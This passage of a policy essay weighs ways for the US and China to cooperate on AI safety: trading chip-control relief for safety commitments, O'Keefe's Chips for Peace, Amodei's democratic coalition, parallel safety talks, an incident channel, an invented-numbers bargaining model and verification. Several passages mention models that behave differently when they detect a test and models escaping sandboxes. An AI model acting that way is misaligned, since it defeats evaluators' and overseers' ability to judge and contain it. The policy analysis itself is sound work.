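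Sheehan is convincing about research and testing, where a reluctant laboratory can run easy tests and report good results. His objection is weaker against Mallaby's main request, because anyone can see whether a Chinese company has published a model's weights, and withholding them reduces the danger whatever the company's motives.

Agreeing to that request would hurt China, however, because its companies have used open models to win customers at home and abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, warn that China would see American pressure on open models as an indirect way to restrain its competitiveness. They reject Mallaby's idea of offering better chips in return for limits on open models. Mallaby replies that China may limit them anyway. The head of one Chinese AI company told him he was unsure how much longer the company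 could keep its models open. Mallaby thinks an agreement would still be needed, because China might restrict a dangerous model at home but let foreigners download it.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in Biden's National Security Council, thinks Mallaby would trade away the American lead just as it was growing. They debated this on the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast episode. McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce at most about 4 percent as much AI computing power that year as Nvidia. He estimated that Huawei's best chip was about a fifth as good as Nvidia's and, based on Huawei's own plans, would be a seventeenth as good within two years. He thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might lack the computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

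McGuire also doubts that China would keep its side of the bargain, partly because its officials associate arms control with the Soviet Union's defeat in the Cold War. Mallaby answers that the United States made agreements with Nikita Khrushchev, who had put missiles in Cuba, because both countries wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Another of Mallaby's friends, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, thinks the comparison is poor because a nuclear weapon is easy to recognise, while a forbidden use of AI is hard to define.

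Mallaby's case also has a weakness, because if the chip controls barely slow China down, China should not concede much to have them lifted. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the related point that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. If McGuire is right instead, relief would be worth a great deal to China but dangerous to give. A trade is possible only if China values relief more than what it loses by accepting the safety measures, and the United States values those measures more than the lead it gives up.

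### A coalition that sets the terms

In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who formerly worked at OpenAI, proposes offering chips to every country that accepts the same safety rules. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech proposing to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Coalition members would regulate their frontier developers to a common standard. The richest would share AI's benefits with poorer members, for example through cash, computing capacity or subsidised access to models. All members would withhold chips and cloud computing from countries that stayed out.

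The plan is attractive because its parts support each other. The shared benefits compensate countries for the burden of regulation, and the export controls stop outsiders from gaining by ignoring the rules. The United States and its allies could credibly threaten to exclude countries, because in 2024 they supplied more than 90 percent of the value in the chip supply chain. Members would write the standards into their own laws. Experts from a central body would inspect the members, who would also assess one another, and a country that broke the rules could lose its access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter version, in which an international agency certifies each country's regulation and countries without a certificate cannot import advanced chips.

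China might find such terms easier to accept than a private deal because everyone would be bound equally, as under the nuclear test ban. But O'Keefe left open whether only democracies could join. He acknowledged that his plan would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted" if China managed to build its own chip industry, which has grown considerably since he wrote. The plan also requires the United States to regulate its own developers first, but the Trump administration has preferred voluntary reviews of new models and rejects international control.

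Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts more weight on winning. In an October 2024 essay he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep key inputs from authoritarian countries. According to *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, the coalition would use AI for "robust military superiority (the stick)" while offering to share AI's benefits (the carrot) with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. Its rivals would eventually do better to accept the offer than to compete.

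By June 2026 Amodei had made the terms of entry a little more general. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the coalition would start with democracies and then welcome countries "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards", and he hoped the whole world would eventually join. Until then, he argued, members should tighten their controls on chips and chipmaking machines and deny both to adversaries. His company competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from such controls, though he had argued for them on security grounds for years.

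The strongest reason to build a lead first is that a close race discourages caution. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* summarises a policy memo in which Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out products with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. McGuire also wants to pair safety talks with tighter controls. He says a longer lead would allow the United States to work out the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them.

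Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, replies that Anthropic never explained how safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial". He expects technical discussion to become harder under a strategy that attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes. The 2026 summits are some evidence against his view, since China agreed to an incident channel while chip rules were tightening. But China agreed only to talk and to pass on warnings, which is much less than adopting American rules.

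In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole race, arguing that racing is against American security interests whatever one thinks of China. Nobody knows how to control a system smarter than people, so a country that built one first might lose control of it and win nothing. Part of Amodei's answer is that a lead gives the democracies time to be careful. This works only if they use that time for safety work, which is difficult when American companies are also racing each other.

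A more basic problem with the coalition as an offer to China is that members would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties, much as Amodei recommends for the United States. The Communist Party would see this as a demand to change how it governs, and it probably would not agree to that for any number of chips. Amodei's plan is mainly for managing without China. It does not depend on China's consent, because he thinks the coalition would leave democracies better able to contain the countries that refused.

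Countries that might join also have reason to wonder whether they would receive the benefits. On 12 June, the day after Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its two newest models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Washington soon lifted the restriction on the weaker model, Claude Fable 5, but in July MacCarthy and Schonander reported that it still limited the other, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

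Amodei's September proposal to the UN Security Council leaves more room for a limited agreement with China. The proposal's first step is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which China could accept without changing its political system.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan's own proposal involves no trade. Under "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI because it considered that necessary for its security, whatever the other did. The two would meet to exchange warnings and testing methods. He thinks this is realistic because the important decisions are domestic, and because leading scientists in both countries still do not know how to keep more powerful models safe. At this stage, he cares more about helping both sides learn than about getting them to adopt identical rules.

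Sheehan also expects each side to learn from the meetings how much the other understands. An American engineer who spends a day asking how Chinese laboratories test for a risk will usually notice whether they have thought about it, while a Chinese official's statement that his government takes the risk "very seriously" proves nothing. Sheehan argues that without such contact, leaders in each country will race harder because they will assume the other country has abandoned all precautions.

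MacCarthy and Schonander support the approach and illustrate it with the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They say Biden and Xi each already wanted humans to control nuclear launches and negotiated only when and how to say so. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and would send technical experts alongside senior officials to avoid repeating the mismatch in Geneva.

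Some precautions are worth taking only if a rival takes them too, and working in parallel doesn't guarantee that. A company that delays a model for six months of testing may lose its customers to one that doesn't. If each government would accept a delay on condition that the other did, deciding separately will give both less safety than they want. Partly for this reason, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that also prefers to rely on self-interest rather than trust, wanted the September talks to take up the pace of frontier development. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that his approach may not be enough.

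Some American supporters of talks also give China reason for caution. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talks let the United States see China's successes and failures in AI. She asked how it could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read that would be more wary of sharing details of a failed test.

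### Which topics rivals can share safely

A method for detecting a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If it would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. Nobody can measure these percentages so exactly, but the comparison helps to sort the topics.

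Testing procedures can mostly be shared. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He would not let them exchange the prompts that get models to reveal sensitive data, or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into them. By the same reasoning, an American laboratory could explain that it tests whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, and how it grades the answers, while keeping the questions and correct answers secret.

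At a Brookings event in October 2026, Sheehan named some problems specific to advanced models. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result may mean only that the model detected it. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he also wanted to compare ways of building sandboxes, the closed computer systems in which developers run models they do not yet trust. A better sandbox does little to make a model more capable, and after the summer's escapes both countries have reason to want one. Comparing designs could still reveal something about how a laboratory protects its secrets.

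MacCarthy and Schonander would add ordinary unreliability, such as defective code or mistaken advice that could damage a power grid. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) supports that choice. It compared more than 40 policy and company texts from the two countries and found that both worried about system reliability and the transparency of algorithms. These topics are less dramatic than a runaway superintelligence and easier to discuss without giving away a military advantage.

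In a related 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues considered whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose secrets or give a rival an opening to do harm. They thought research on verification methods and shared protocols was suitable. A Cold War parallel is the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. McGuire recalls that the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on these, since neither country wanted a thief or a rogue officer to use the other's weapons.

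For years, China has required companies to register and test certain models. Sheehan thinks American officials could, in turn, learn from how it updates technical standards, though they should not copy its censorship.

### A standing dialogue on incidents

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose permanent talks modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Officials would agree on definitions of AI incidents, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for warnings, and review each incident afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that include engineers, company representatives and cybersecurity officials. The incident channel agreed in September would provide only part of this.

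The reviews are perhaps the most useful part. In a crisis, neither side has time to explain how its AI agents work, but six weeks later the two sides could go through what each had believed and why. Godek and Elmgren think the maritime talks lasted because they were regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

Those talks also show that a political dispute can shut a channel down. China cancelled them, among others, over Pelosi's visit, and they did not resume until 2024. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh try to reduce this risk by having civilian agencies run the channel and use it regularly between emergencies. They suggest that the State Department and China's foreign ministry host it, with technical support from America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Cyberspace Administration of China. The existing military telephone link would be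 too slow, since a call requires 48 hours' notice.

They expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part. They answer that neither government can demand concessions for something both need. China's 2025 national emergency plan already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This argument holds only while the two countries' fears are roughly equal. If an American model had just damaged American banks but not Chinese ones, China could again demand concessions.

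### A bargain in invented numbers

The conditions for trading chips for safety are easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented, and nobody knows the real values.

Suppose that relief from chip controls is worth 10 to China if it lasts and nothing if the United States soon reverses it. China loses 4 by making the safety commitment either way. If China thinks relief will last with probability *p*, its expected net gain is 10*p* − 4, so it should accept only if *p* is above 0.4.

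The United States loses 5 by giving relief, whether or not China complies, and gains 6 if China does. If it thinks China will comply with probability *q*, it expects 6*q* − 5, which is positive only if *q* is above about 0.83. If both sides keep their promises, China ends up 6 better off and the United States only 1. American officials therefore need much more confidence than Chinese ones that the other side will keep its promises.

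Verification can provide that confidence. Suppose American officials put the probability of compliance at 0.6 without inspections and 0.9 with them. Inspections would then turn their expected loss of 1.4 into an expected gain of 0.4. But inspectors in Chinese data centres may see things China wants to hide. If that increases China's loss under the commitment from 4 to 7, China will refuse unless it is at least 70 percent sure that relief will last.

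*Reversibility* helps the United States in another way. If it could end relief as soon as it caught China cheating, it might lose 2 instead of 5, and would then need only about 67 percent confidence that China would comply. But this power could also deter China from agreeing, because a president who can end relief over a broken promise might also end it over Taiwan. The American reversals over the H20 gave China little reason to believe that any chip policy would last. A written list of the breaches that would end relief, and a panel to decide whether one had occurred, would protect China better than a general promise of goodwill.

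| Invented case | China needs this confidence that relief will last | The US needs this confidence that China will comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original terms | Above 0.40 | Above 0.83 |
| Inspections raise China's cost to 7 | Above 0.70 | Above 0.83 |
| The US can cut its loss from cheating to 2 | Above 0.40 | Above 0.67 |
| Chinese chips reduce the value of relief to 3 | No level is enough | Above 0.83 |

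In the last case, China would give up 4 to gain 3, so even a perfect guarantee would not produce a deal. China's weak demand for the H200 suggests that relief on second-tier chips may already be close to this point. Better Chinese chips would also reduce what the United States loses by granting relief, but China would still lose by the deal. The United States would have to offer something China valued more or ask China to give up less.

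*Step-by-step exchange* limits the damage from misplaced trust. If the original deal is split into five equal parts, China receives relief worth 2 and takes on a burden of 0.8 in each part, while the United States risks 1 at a time rather than 5 at once. If China cheats in the first part, it avoids the burden of 0.8 but gives up four more parts worth 1.2 each, or 4.8. In a single exchange, it could have avoided all 4 and lost nothing. Each round in which China complies also gives American officials evidence to use in deciding on the next.

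The last round is a weak point, because by then China has nothing more to lose by cheating. Licences that must be renewed every year would avoid this, since there would be no final round. Some commitments also can't be split into rounds, such as a promise to withhold a dangerous open model, which fails completely once someone publishes the model.

The form of relief matters as much as its size. Nobody can recall a chip after a Chinese company has installed it, but rented computing power is easier to cut off, so licences to rent would suit a step-by-step exchange better than chip sales. China would probably value them less for the same reason. McGuire mentioned the ease of cutting off access as one argument for letting Chinese companies use American clouds, although he now considers their access a serious loophole.

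### What inspectors could check

The safety commitments that matter most are often the hardest to verify. Anyone can see when a developer publishes a model's weights. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling, but satellite photographs do not show what the chips inside are doing. Sellers know how many chips they have delivered, but smugglers and resellers can move them.

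Finding out what a company trained requires access to the chips or to their records. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a record of the training data and settings. Inspectors could later rerun short stretches of the training to check whether the record matched the snapshots. They would need to know where the chips were, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply of new ones. The method might show that a company had stayed below an agreed limit on computing power without requiring it to publish its model.

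O'Keefe thought such techniques might be highly reliable while protecting some secrets, but he did not know how well they would withstand a determined government. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop. He also expected governments to be stricter with private companies than with their own military or intelligence laboratories, which are the least likely to admit foreign inspectors.

An inspector with full access to a Chinese model could repeat its developer's safety tests and still be misled if the model recognised that it was being tested. For the same reason, even an honest government can be wrong about whether its models are safe. At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI, partly because the necessary data did not exist. He preferred to begin with standards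 and guidelines.

For now, the easiest commitments to enforce are narrow and visible. China could agree that companies would not publish the weights of a model that exceeded a defined hacking threshold, and the United States could renew certain computing licences each year as long as the companies complied. Both governments would need a shared test for that threshold, which they could develop in the technical talks that Sheehan and Singer recommend. That would connect work in parallel to a later trade, although Sheehan and Singer would both keep chips out of those talks.
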